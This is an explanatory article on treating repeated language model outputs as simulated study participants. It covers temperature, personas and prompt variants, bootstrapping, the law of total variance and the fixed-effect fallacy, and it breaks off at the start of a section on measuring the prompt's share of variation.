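# Treating resampled language model outputs as study participants, and the statistical problems this creates

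## What does it mean to run a language model as a study participant?

A *large language model* is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, which sets the billions of numbers inside it, called its *weights*. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the models can respond to almost any question written in plain language, psychologists and other social scientists have started giving them the personality inventories, moral dilemmas and reasoning puzzles that they give to people, and comparing the answers.

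Unlike a study of people, which has many participants, a study of a model has only one program. Researchers usually get around this by querying the program repeatedly and counting each set of outputs as one participant's answers. Such a set is called a *simulated subject*. Each conversation makes one simulated subject, so researchers can create a thousand instead of fifteen at little extra cost.

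### How a model produces an answer

The text that goes into a model is the *prompt*. The model processes it as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and uses these to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

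Suppose a questionnaire item calls for a one-word reply, and the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.70, "unsure" 0.20 and "disagree" 0.10 (these figures are invented). The probabilities of all the possible answers, under one exact prompt and setting, are the model's *response distribution*. Each query returns only one word, and a second query may return a different word even though the model has not changed.

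The setting that matters most here is the *temperature*, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities in the example don't change. At $T=0.5$ "agree" rises to 0.91, while "unsure" falls to 0.07 and "disagree" to 0.02. At $T=2$ "agree" falls to 0.52, with 0.28 for "unsure" and 0.20 for "disagree". As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. So a researcher can make the simulated subjects disagree with each other more, or hardly at all, by changing one number unrelated to the question.

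Temperature 0 should make a model give the same answer every time, but in practice it usually does so, not always. The psychologist Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes the variation to rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure and, worst for replication, model updates that the provider does not announce. Some newer models do not let researchers choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default, and that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar rejection from one of the GPT-5 models.

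Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply; Claude Opus 5 does so by default. The probability of "agree" then depends on that reasoning, which varies from one query to the next, so nobody can read the response distribution off a single step. The practical way to find it is to ask many times and count the answers.

A *run* is one fresh query, with no memory of earlier queries. Answering does not change the model's weights, so every run starts from the same state. A *session* is one continuous conversation, in which earlier questions and answers stay in the model's input and can influence later answers. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that this pushes later answers towards agreement with earlier ones. If an accident of wording produced the first reply, the consistency of the later replies comes from the conversation and is little evidence of any stable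 trait.

### Fifteen chats and fifty people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of the design. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and intend, and psychologists have several standard tests of it, mostly short stories with questions. Strachan and colleagues gave five such tests to people they recruited online and to three main models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B.

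| Test | What the respondent has to work out | Stories | People | Chats per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where a character will look for an object that someone moved in their absence | 7 | 51 | 15 |
| Irony | Whether a speaker means a remark literally | 12 | 50 | 15 |
| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | 15 | 51 | 15 |
| Hinting | What an indirect remark is asking for | 16 | 48 | 15 |
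| Strange stories | Why a character says something untrue | 12 | 50 | 15 |

That makes 250 people and, for each model, 75 chats. Each chat covered one whole test, with the stories in a fixed order, so each simulated subject was a session in the sense above. Experimenters typed the stories into the ChatGPT website for the two GPT models and used a script, at temperature 0.7, for LLaMA2. They scored every answer and averaged the scores within each chat and within each person. For each test, they compared each model's 15 chat averages with the 50 or so human averages.

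They counted chats this way because ChatGPT could use earlier messages within a chat but kept nothing from one chat to the next. Each new chat was therefore "a blank slate with a new naive participant".

GPT-4 scored above the human sample on the irony, hinting and strange stories tests, and well below it on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall, did the reverse, with a perfect faux pas score in all but one chat. Nearly all people and models got everything right on false belief, so the scores barely varied and Strachan and colleagues ran no significance tests on them.

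In a follow-up, Strachan and colleagues changed what counted as a simulated subject. They wrote 18 new items, six stories in three versions each, and gave every item its own chat so that no answer could affect another. Fifteen repetitions made 270 chats per model, and 900 new people answered one item each. A simulated subject was now one answer from one chat, whereas in the main tests it had been a conversation containing 7 to 16 stories. The term "independent observation" covers both. The follow-up also undermined LLaMA2's earlier success, because the model was no more likely to report that a speaker knew the awkward fact when the story implied this than when the story gave no hint either way.

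The models are long out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from its API, the programming interface through which researchers' scripts send prompts. OpenAI plans to withdraw the later GPT-5 on December 11.

The assumption that each new chat is a blank slate is also out of date, at least on the ChatGPT website. *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, dates the change to April 10, 2025, and OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* confirms that ChatGPT can draw on past chats unless the user turns this off. Temporary chats create no new memories, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they may still make some use of earlier conversations for safety purposes. Someone who repeated the 2023 procedure by hand today from an ordinary account could end up with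 fifteen "naive participants" that all had access to earlier chats containing the test. This is one of the reasons Lin recommends the API in the workflow paper.

Researchers still use the design. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) ran 100 debates among groups of four model-driven agents, with 20 debates in each of five conditions, and analysed them with the test a psychologist would use for five separate groups of people. In November, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared models with human data from two earlier studies and warned that many trials in one of its formats repeat the same few prompts, so the number of trials overstates the number of different prompts.

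### Two aims

Strachan and colleagues studied the models themselves and used people as a point of comparison. Other researchers use models to study people, because people are slow and expensive to recruit. They might have a model fill in a survey in place of respondents, or run an experiment on it and report the result as a finding about human behaviour.

Lin calls the model an "evaluation target" when researchers want to describe the model itself, and a "human simulator" when they use it as a substitute for people. Lin also names two roles that matter less here, a research tool for jobs such as coding text and a cognitive model for claims that its internal workings resemble human thought. The first two roles differ in their *target of inference*, which is what a researcher wants a result to generalise to. The target of a description is the model, perhaps only one version of it, while the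 target of a substitution is a human population. Lin asks for much more evidence for substitution. The outputs should match data from a specific group of people in their average, their spread, and the correlations between answers to different questions.

A language model's output can be informative about the model but a poor substitute for human responses. In the faux pas test, GPT-4 mostly replied that the story did not contain enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every story right. This helps describe GPT-4 because it separates a failure to infer from a reluctance to commit. But anyone who had used GPT-4 to predict how people answer the original question would have been wrong. Similarly, if fifteen chats produce nearly identical scores, that is worth reporting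 about the model, but it makes the chats a poor stand-in for fifty people whose scores differ.

### The statistics

A *population* is the whole group that a conclusion is about, such as all English-speaking adults. A *sample* is the part of that group the researcher measured. Suppose five people take a test made up of ten stories and score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a mean of 8. The *variance* measures how far the scores spread around the mean. It is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from the mean, divided by one less than the number of people, which here is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 1.58, and is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the mean.

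Variance measures how much people differ from one another, while the *standard error* measures how much their mean would typically change if the researcher repeated the study with five other people from the same population. For independent observations, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, $s/\sqrt{n}$, so here it is $1.58/\sqrt{5} = 0.71$. With fifty people and the same standard deviation, it would be 0.22, because the mean varies less between larger samples even though individuals differ just as much.

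A *significance test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if two groups did not really differ. That probability is the *p-value*, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. GPT-4's lead over people on irony had a p-value of 0.040, just under the threshold, while its lead on strange stories had one of about 0.00001. With more observations, smaller gaps become significant.

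A great deal depends on $n$, the number of cases that a test counts as independent. The entity counted as one case is the *unit of analysis*. When fifty people each read twelve strange stories and gave 600 answers in total, Strachan and colleagues counted 50 cases, because twelve answers from one reader all depend on that reader's patience, vocabulary and mood. They treated the models the same way, so 180 answers from 15 chats gave an $n$ of 15.

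According to Lin, the independent unit in a language model study depends on the design. It should be the model when the study compares several models, the wording when it compares different wordings within one model, and the run or session only when it measures how repeatable the answers are.

Whether a study counts runs or scenarios as participants can change the result a good deal. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times per model at temperature 0, for a total of 6,750 runs per model. The 30 runs of a scenario almost always agreed, so they carried little more information than one run, and *GYROval* counts 225 cases. Counting the runs instead would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30).

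Runs of a language model at an ordinary temperature vary, sometimes about as much as people do. Suppose a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen adults a yes-or-no question and 70 say yes. The standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 4.6 percentage points, and it indicates how far 70% is likely to lie from the share of all adults who would say yes. If the researcher then runs a model 100 times on the same question, with one prompt, and 70 runs return yes, the standard error is again 4.6 points, but it now indicates how far 70% is likely to lie from the model's own probability of saying yes to that prompt. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would fall below half a point, but it would still describe uncertainty only about that probability.

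In the 2027 review, Lin accepts that fresh runs may be independent draws from a model's response distribution, but denies that they are independent in the way that different people's answers are. On this view, a model is neither one participant whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of separate individuals. Researchers write $n = 100$ for a hundred runs of a model just as they do for a hundred people, even though the runs all come from one set of weights.

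## How are many simulated subjects made from one model?

Every simulated subject made from one model uses the same weights. Differences between subjects can come from the random draw of tokens, the text of the prompt, or numbers that a researcher feeds into the model alongside the text.

### Repeating one prompt

The simplest procedure is to run the model repeatedly with the same prompt and temperature, so that only the sampled tokens vary. Each run counts as one subject. If the test has several questions, each session counts as one subject, as with the fifteen chats per test that Strachan and colleagues used.

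Researchers have not agreed on a temperature for generating simulated subjects. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, chose 0.7 because it was the industry standard at the time. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran twelve classic psychology and economics experiments on language models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, and chose 1.0 so that the answers would vary enough to imitate a population. In the earlier example, where a model replies "agree" with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, about 70 of 100 simulated subjects would agree at 1.0 and about 81 at 0.7.

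### The Turing Experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) presented a systematic method for making simulated subjects, called the Turing Experiment. It tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a study with a whole sample of people, whereas Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a computer can pass for one person. A program builds a prompt from a participant's details and an experimental condition, then joins the model's output to the prompt to make a *record* of one simulated person's part in the study.

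One of Aher and colleagues' studies used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Each prompt described an offer, such as Mr. Wagner keeping $6 and offering Ms. Huang $4, and stopped just before Ms. Huang's decision. They varied only the offer and the names. They took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, and put "Mr." or "Ms." before each to make 1,000 names, each standing for one person. From the million possible pairings they chose 10,000, so that each name received an offer in ten of them.

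They did not run each prompt many times. They read the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{p(c_i \mid s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the permitted answers, and the validity rate $Z$ is the probability that the model continues with any of those answers. If a model assigns probability 0.42 to "accept" and 0.56 to "reject" (invented figures), then $Z$ is 0.98 and the acceptance probability is 0.42/0.98, or about 0.43. This is the share of valid runs that would produce "accept" if the researcher ran the prompt infinitely often.

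Models are sensitive to wording, so a researcher who keeps rewording a prompt can end up with whichever version gives the hoped-for finding. Aher and colleagues reworded prompts only to push the validity rate, $Z$, towards 1, before testing their hypotheses. In the Ultimatum Game, $Z$ reached 99.5% for the largest model.

That model's acceptance rates followed the human pattern. It accepted nearly all offers of $5 or more and few of $0 or $1, while the smaller models accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer. The names also had consistent effects. A pair of names that made the model more likely to accept $2 also made it more likely to accept $3, and the correlations among offers of $1 to $4 were above 0.9. Aher and colleagues took this as support for using names to simulate different individuals. But much of the consistency may come from the titles "Mr." and "Ms." rather than from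 differences between individual characters. On average, a "Mr." accepted $2 from a "Ms." 60% of the time and a "Ms." accepted $2 from a "Mr." 20% of the time, with very little overlap between the acceptance rates of the two sets of pairs.

The simulation of a longer study, Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, built each subject's record step by step. In the original experiment, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. At each of the 30 shock levels, the program described the situation, had the model write what the participant did, and used a second query to classify that text as giving the shock or not. It then added the experimenter's scripted reaction and moved to the next level with the whole record still in the prompt, so each simulated subject was one continuous session. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued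 to the final shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

### Reading the answer probabilities

Repeated runs of a model can only estimate the probability of an answer. Reading the probability directly takes one query and leaves no sampling error. The probabilities are fixed, so there are no simulated subjects until the researcher draws answers from them. The researcher can draw any number of answers without querying the model again.

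The method needs short answers and access to the model's probabilities, which providers restrict. OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most likely tokens, as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Response Generation*, so it may not return a probability for an unlikely answer. Many replies also open with a phrase like "My answer is", so the first token may not be the answer. With models that write out reasoning first, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, and these apply only to that particular reasoning.

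They compared eight ways of getting multiple-choice answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated responses to US and German political surveys. To test stability, they presented the options as full text or as letters, in the original or the reversed order. They measured agreement between the answers with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the largest models, kappa was 0.27 for reading the first token and 0.74 when the software forced the model to output one option from a fixed list. They advise against reading token probabilities for simulated surveys. This does not contradict Aher and colleagues, because the probabilities are exact for a given prompt and layout but can be quite different in another layout.

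### Changing the prompt

Most studies that use a model in place of people vary the prompt as well as resampling its output. They usually do this with persona prompts, and they count each persona as one subject.

Researchers can base the personas on real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave the model the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of respondents from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They could then compare each simulated subject's answer with the real person's. They did the same with a survey of values in 63 countries, using fewer details about each person.

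Yeykelis and colleagues worked from published studies, so they matched their personas to the make-up of each sample and not to individuals. They created 19,447 personas for 45 marketing experiments, as many as the original studies had participants, and gave each its own run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. (Yeykelis works for Viewpoints AI, a company.)

Liu and colleagues described the simulated participants in layers to see what each layer added. Their *blank* design repeats a prompt with no participant description. The *role-play* design adds an instruction to act as a human participant. The *demographic* design adds details such as age, gender and education, and the *backstory* design adds a narrative about the person's life and personality. Another model, Gemini 3, wrote the backstories without seeing the experiments, and reviewers checked them for hints at the answers. The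 researchers ran all four designs on ten models, with 6,588 simulated participants for each design on each model, or 263,520 in total. Backstories brought the results closer to the human findings for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and took them further away for 11.

With one run per persona, a researcher cannot tell whether two subjects differ because of their descriptions or because of random sampling. Running each persona several times separates these two causes. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) ran 7,530 personas three times each in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models.

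A researcher can also change parts of the prompt that don't describe the participant, for example by rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers, adding typing errors, or putting an unrelated passage in front. QSTN makes several of these changes automatically, mainly as a check on other results. In an earlier test by the same group, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Differences in answers caused by such changes are prompt artifacts. A researcher who counts fifty rewordings as fifty participants presents the model's sensitivity to wording as disagreement between people.

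### Asking for the whole distribution

Some researchers ask the model to state how likely each option is, either for a group or for one described person, instead of collecting individual answers. Chen and colleagues asked their questions both ways.

Asking a model how people would answer a question produces a forecast, which can differ from the distribution of the model's own answers. A model might answer "agree" in 95 of 100 runs and still estimate that 60% of people agree (invented figures). Repeating the request 100 times gives 100 forecasts, none of which represents a participant. Their spread shows how unstable the forecast is and has little to do with how much people disagree.

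Ahnert and colleagues kept the personas, had the model state a distribution of answers for each one, and averaged the distributions within groups such as women or residents of one state. Across their four surveys, this method came closest to the spread of answers in the corresponding human groups. Having the model pick a single option usually worked better for predicting an individual's answer.

### Conditioning on trait scores

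In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) describe a person to the model with five numbers, one score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They computed these scores for 15,775 people from their answers to a 50-statement personality questionnaire. They then trained an add-on for each of two small open models, without changing the models' own weights. The add-on turns the five scores into extra input and small adjustments to the model's calculations. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about 0.4% of the model's size. They trained each add-on to predict each person's real answers to 30 of the statements.

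Each simulated subject starts with five scores, drawn at random from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the human scores. These scores stay the same for every statement the subject answers. For each statement, the model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the software draws one digit at random using those probabilities. If the software always took the most likely digit, two subjects with the same scores would answer identically, and the variation specific to each statement would disappear.

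Milano and Marocco checked whether the statements grouped into traits as they do in human data, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The smaller model reached about 0.85 on the 20 statements left out of training. Persona prompts that gave it the same five scores as text reached only 0.46 to 0.50. Two halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.99.

Part of this resemblance is built in, as they acknowledge, because the simulation started from the human averages and correlations. So they also gave the simulated subjects questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The correlations between these measures and the five traits resembled the published human ones, with an average correlation of 0.87 between the two patterns. But a crude rule that the four desirable traits always go together, and neuroticism goes the other way, scored 0.82 without a language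 model.

### One session or one run per question

When a study has several questions, the researcher must decide whether each simulated subject answers them in one session or in separate runs. Kreutner and colleagues compared three arrangements of a 16-question survey on feelings towards social groups. The table gives the tokens for one persona and the computing time for running all 7,530 personas three times each on Llama-3.3-70B.

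| Arrangement | What the model has in view | Queries per subject | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per question | The persona and that question | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| One session, question by question | Also all earlier questions and answers | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| All questions in one prompt | The persona and every question | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

For this model, putting all the questions in one prompt matched human subgroups about 8% better than using separate runs. Some smaller models did best with one of the other arrangements.

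The arrangement can also change the answers drastically. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted curves of the form $\beta x^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the amount and a $\rho$ near 1 means that ratings rise in proportion to it. For wins rated by GPT-5 nano, $\rho$ was 0.16 when each amount had its own run, 0.34 when earlier ratings were in view, and 0.98 when all the amounts were in one list. The fitted rating for a £12 win was therefore 1.5, 2.3 and 11 times the rating for a £1 win, respectively. In the list version, 25 of 30 simulated subjects returned the amount itself, 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg point out that asking for a list of numbers may have encouraged this.

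Separate runs keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, but they also leave nothing to link one subject's answers. In the separate-run version, each subject was a set of 80 ratings, and a numbered seed decided their order. Order cannot matter when no run has access to any other, so swapping ratings of the same amount between two subjects would make no systematic difference. Repeating a subject's persona in every run would link its answers, but Marks and Vollberg gave all their subjects the same short instruction.

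### Two meanings of resampling

Researchers use "resampling" to mean two things. One is querying the model again to get new outputs. The other is bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly, with replacement, from outputs already collected.

Suppose five chats score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a test. To bootstrap them, a computer draws five scores from this set with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. One draw might be 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10, with a mean of 7.8. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the means estimates the standard error. Here it is about 0.63, a little below the 0.71 from the usual formula, because the bootstrap treats the five scores as the whole population and so divides the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four. A sixth chat could score 3, but the bootstrap can never draw that score from the existing five.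 The bootstrap estimates uncertainty about results from this model under this prompt, and its accuracy depends on how well the stored outputs represent what the model would produce.

Marks and Vollberg used the bootstrap to decide how many simulated subjects, or "LLM-participants", they needed. In the separate-run version, each one consisted of 170 runs, 80 for ratings and 90 for choices between a gamble and a sure amount. From an earlier dataset with 60 LLM-participants per model, they drew 100 samples at each size tested, from 5 to 60, and recorded how much their estimates varied. Standard errors were about 1.4 times as large with 30 LLM-participants as with 60, as the square-root rule predicts. But doubling the number from 30 would typically have reduced the standard error by only 0.5% of the estimate's value, and by 15.9% at most, so they settled on 30. The earlier dataset used slightly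 different prompts, and they did not test whether that mattered.

For the results themselves, they resampled whole LLM-participants 2,000 times, keeping each one's answers together. They state that the resulting intervals cover the choice and order of the questions and the randomness of the draw, "not variability across a population of humans, of models, or of model versions". They could not fully control this randomness. They requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0, and the service they used to access the models does not report the temperature it applied.

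Liu and colleagues also bootstrap stored records, 200 times per study, to put a standard error on their agreement score, which is roughly the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. They resample individual responses, even when one subject gives several, so someone who makes four guesses in a four-round game contributes four separate entries. Answers from the same subject often resemble each other, so the standard errors may well be too small, and Liu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as descriptive.

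They also reworded the demographic prompt twice without changing its information and queried the models again. In four tests, each with one model on one study, the highest and lowest scores across the three wordings differed by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Bootstrapping the answers to a single wording cannot measure this variation.

Whether the computer resamples responses or whole studies also matters. Adding demographic details to the role-play instruction raised the average score in eight of the ten models, and by 0.034 overall. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole studies, the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.008 to 0.076, so the true gain could be zero.

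### Access and cost

Repeated queries are cheap. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on both of their studies. Liu and colleagues paid between $0.20 and $10.37 to run all 6,588 simulated participants through one model and one design.

| Procedure | Source of variation | One subject | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one prompt | Draw of tokens | One run or session | Any API or chat website | At least one query per subject |
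| Reading probabilities | None for a given prompt | None until the researcher draws answers | Token probabilities, which many APIs give only in part | One query per prompt |
| Names, personas, backstories | Prompt text and draw of tokens | One name or persona | Any API, plus descriptions of people | At least one query per persona, with longer prompts |
| Rewording, reordering, unrelated text | Prompt text and draw of tokens | None that resembles a person | Any API | One set of queries per version |
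| Asking for the distribution | The persona, if any, and instability of the forecast | None | Any API | One query per question for each group or persona |
| Conditioning on trait scores | Draw of scores and draw of answers | One set of five scores | Open weights and human answers for training | Training on one consumer graphics card |

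## How does the choice of prompts limit the variation that can be observed?

Simulated subjects made from one model can differ because the model samples tokens at random or because their prompts differ. The law of total variance separates these two kinds of variation exactly, and it shows that the choice of prompts limits how large the second kind can be.

### The law of total variance

Let $Y$ be an answer, expressed as a number, and let $X$ be the prompt that produced it. By the *law of total variance*,

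$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given". The first term, the *within-prompt variance*, is the variance of the answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The second term, the *between-prompt variance*, is the variance across prompts of the average answer to each prompt.

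The rule holds because an answer's difference from the overall mean is the sum of its difference from its own prompt's average and that average's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross-product. The cross-product averages to zero because the differences between a prompt's answers and their average cancel out.

With one prompt there is only one average, so the second term, the variance between prompt averages, is zero regardless of the number of runs.

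If a yes/no question is scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a prompt that produces "yes" with probability $p$ has an average answer of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. A prompt with a 0.9 chance of "yes" has variance 0.09. Suppose a researcher uses ten prompts equally often, five with a 0.9 chance of "yes" and five with a 0.1 chance. The variance within each prompt is still 0.09, but the ten averages all lie 0.4 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the between-prompt variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The total variance is 0.25, the maximum for a yes/no question.

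The second term also has a ceiling. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest average answers in the prompt set, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) \le \frac{(M-m)^2}{4}$$

Every prompt's average lies within $(M-m)/2$ of the midpoint between $M$ and $m$, so the mean squared distance from the midpoint is at most $(M-m)^2/4$. The mean squared distance is smallest when measured from the true mean, so the variance cannot exceed this limit either. It reaches the limit when half the runs come from prompts with average $M$ and half from prompts with average $m$, as in the example, where $0.8^2/4 = 0.16$. If all the prompts have averages between 0.85 and 0.95, the limit is 0.0025, and adding hundreds more prompts in that range does not raise it.

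| Prompt set (invented figures) | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.85 | 0.0875 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0576 | 0.1476 |
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One prompt at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same total variance because about half the answers are "yes" in both, and the total variance of a yes/no item depends only on the overall share of "yes". The total would be the same whether different prompts consistently got different answers or each prompt got "yes" about half the time. Only repeated runs of each prompt can distinguish these cases. The between-prompt share of the total, 64% in the fourth row, is the *intraclass correlation*, which will matter for working out how many independent observations a study has.

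Changing the temperature shifts variance between the within-prompt and between-prompt parts. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the two prompts' probabilities of "yes" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The within-prompt variance rises to 0.1875 and the between-prompt variance falls to 0.0625. Near temperature 0, nearly all of the total variance of 0.25 is between prompts.

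The same split works for answers with no numerical order, such as a choice of political party. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a paper on models that judge other models' answers, represents each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen option, and measures variation by squared distances between lists. The total is then 1 minus the sum of the squared overall shares of the options. For a yes/no item, the total and both parts are exactly twice what they would be using ordinary variance.

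### Too few runs per prompt

The law describes each prompt's true average, which a researcher can only estimate. Suppose all ten prompts have exactly a 0.9 chance of "yes", so the between-prompt variance is zero. With five runs per prompt, the observed averages will still differ because of sampling noise, and their variance will be about 0.09/5, or 0.018. That is about seven times the maximum variance for prompts whose true averages range from 0.85 to 0.95. With 30 runs per prompt, the variance from noise falls to about 0.003.

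*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns about this error and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the simple calculation is reasonably stable only when most prompts have at least 20 to 30 responses and very few have under five. With fewer responses, it recommends a statistical model that pulls the noisy averages towards each other. Subtracting the expected noise also works, but the estimate can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how well models cope with altered prompts, uses the same law and presents its prompt component as an upper bound on the variation caused by the alterations themselves.

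### A sample from an undefined population

In a survey of people, the variance in the sample estimates the variance in a population that the researcher can name, such as adults living in Germany. In a simulation, the prompt set takes the place of that sample. The averages in the law run over the prompts the researcher wrote, with the weights the researcher gave them. But there is no list of all the prompts someone could have written, and no agreed probability for choosing each one. The third and fourth rows of the table use the same two kinds of prompt in different proportions, and the between-prompt variance is 0.0576 in one and 0.16 in the other. Neither value is correct, because nobody has defined the population that either prompt set represents.

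Personas based on real people partly avoid the problem. When Chen and colleagues described respondents from the General Social Survey, the facts in the prompts came from a proper sample of Americans, but the wording around them did not. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted two vaccine attitudes of 340 respondents to the same survey from six facts about each. Putting the respondent's party first, in a prompt styled as a formal survey, brought two of the models closer to people's real answers about federal oversight. Such changes can also worsen the match to the overall distribution of answers, as the rest of the paper's title says. A researcher therefore can't simply look for one best wording, because the wording that best predicts individuals may poorly reproduce the spread of the group's answers.

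A study can limit its claims to the prompts it used. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* does this by treating its prompts as a "declared census", with equal weight for each, so its variance figures describe only the listed prompts. A study can also treat its prompts as random draws and state the population they come from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) takes this approach, but only when all the variants measure the same thing, which requires them to share the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Under that rule, changing the answer labels from 1–5 to A–E might create a different instrument, although most people who write questionnaires would call the change trivial.

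### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists met this problem decades ago in experiments on reading words. Suppose fifty people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and they read the nouns faster. An ordinary significance test shows whether the gap would probably survive with fifty other people, but not whether it would survive with twenty other nouns. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the test that people read nouns faster in general, since the chosen nouns may just happen to be short. Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Statisticians call a factor *fixed* when the study includes every case the conclusion covers, and *random* when the cases are a sample from a larger set. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed in the analysis and then draw a conclusion about words that were not in the study.

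In simulated experiments, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests which allowed for variation in only the people, or only the words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With the usual intended rate of 5%, that would mean a false positive in at least half of experiments in which there is no real effect.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that the problem extends well beyond words. In tests of implicit racial attitudes, for example, participants see photographs of particular Black and White people, and researchers draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups, seldom allowing for the choice of photographs. Katie Wolsiefer writes that such results extend to new participants "only if the exact same stimuli are used". Judd, Westfall and Kenny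 recommend a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates separate variances for people and for stimuli. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, makes the same complaint about tasks and research sites, which psychologists want to generalise over but rarely treat as samples.

In the extreme case, a study runs one prompt a thousand times and has a stimulus sample of one. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ, as prompts clearly do.

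The fallacy is also worse with simulated subjects than it was in the word-list studies by Clark's colleagues, which at least sampled people. With a persona prompt, the researcher's text supplies both the question and the person answering it. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt and the model's weights together as both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Five hundred personas in one template therefore provide five hundred descriptions but only one template, and a significance test that uses the number of personas as its sample size doesn't account for variation between templates.

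### Three measurements of the prompt's share

Three studies from 2026 measured how much of the variation in models' answers came from the prompt. Their results seem to contradict each other.

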